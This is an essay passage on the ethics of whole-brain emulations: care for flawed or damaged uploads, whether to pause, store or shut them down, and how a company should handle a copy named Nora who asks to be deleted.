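Some emulations may need care from the start. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations whom "we have a duty to take care of". He thought researchers might not be allowed to switch them off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version.

Linssen and Koene describe how an incomplete brain map could cause the damage. When scientists checked a map of a fly larva's brain by hand, they found signs that it left out some of the connections between cells. If a person's memories depend on those connections, gaps in her map could erase or distort them, as a head injury can. Software can find more connections if it runs longer, but each extra hour finds fewer, so somebody has to decide when to stop paying for more computing time.

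There is a good case for storing the damaged woman, because better software might later find the missing connections in the same images. But researchers would build the better version from the original scan, so it wouldn't remember the year she had lived through. She would still be in storage while a healthier copy used her name.

According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also raised the case of emulations that have rights but can't express their wishes, or whose existence isn't worth experiencing. He asked when anyone should shut them down and whether to store them indefinitely. For human patients in this position, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. An emulation might have a better spokesperson in the original person, if she is alive, or in a healthy copy made from a better scan. Either would share the emulation's values and much of the same past. But either may also be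 embarrassed by the emulation or want the money, so neither should decide alone.

If the emulation seems to be in pain, its carers could pause it while they decide what to do. That would stop the pain at once and do no further damage. They ought to set a date for the decision, because it is easy to forget a patient who is no longer suffering.

### If she asks to be deleted

Hanson expects that ems will usually have a right to suicide. If Nora has understood the alternatives and still wants to end, keeping her running would treat her as the company's possession. The construct in *Neuromancer* also asks to be erased, and few readers will think Case should refuse for the construct's own good.

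The company benefits from her request to be deleted and controls the conditions in which she makes it. It could leave her alone for a subjective year with nothing to read and then offer her deletion. Before anyone acts on the request, she should have spent some time with other people and something to do, and somebody who gains nothing from her death should have asked her more than once whether she still wants it. If she changes her mind once people visit her, she probably asked because she was lonely. These safeguards would cost money, but far less than the company would save by not running her for decades.

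Storage might be a safer way to grant her wish if she hates her present circumstances. The philosopher Francesca Minerva and Sandberg make a similar suggestion for terminally ill people in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* (2017), arguing that ending a patient's life in order to freeze her differs ethically from euthanasia because the aim is to give her more life later. But storage doesn't suit someone whose main fear is that a stranger will start her again. An upload has better reason for that fear than a frozen patient, since anyone who steals her file can run it.

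To honour that second kind of request, the company would have to destroy every file of her life since the copy began. It would also have to consider the first snapshot, which anybody could use to start another forty-five-year-old Nora. The snapshot isn't hers alone, because the other 199 copies also began from it, and some may want the company to keep it as a backup. If the original Nora is alive, she may have the best claim to decide. The copy who wants to be gone can end her own life, but she may not be able to stop someone from starting another copy who remembers her childhood.
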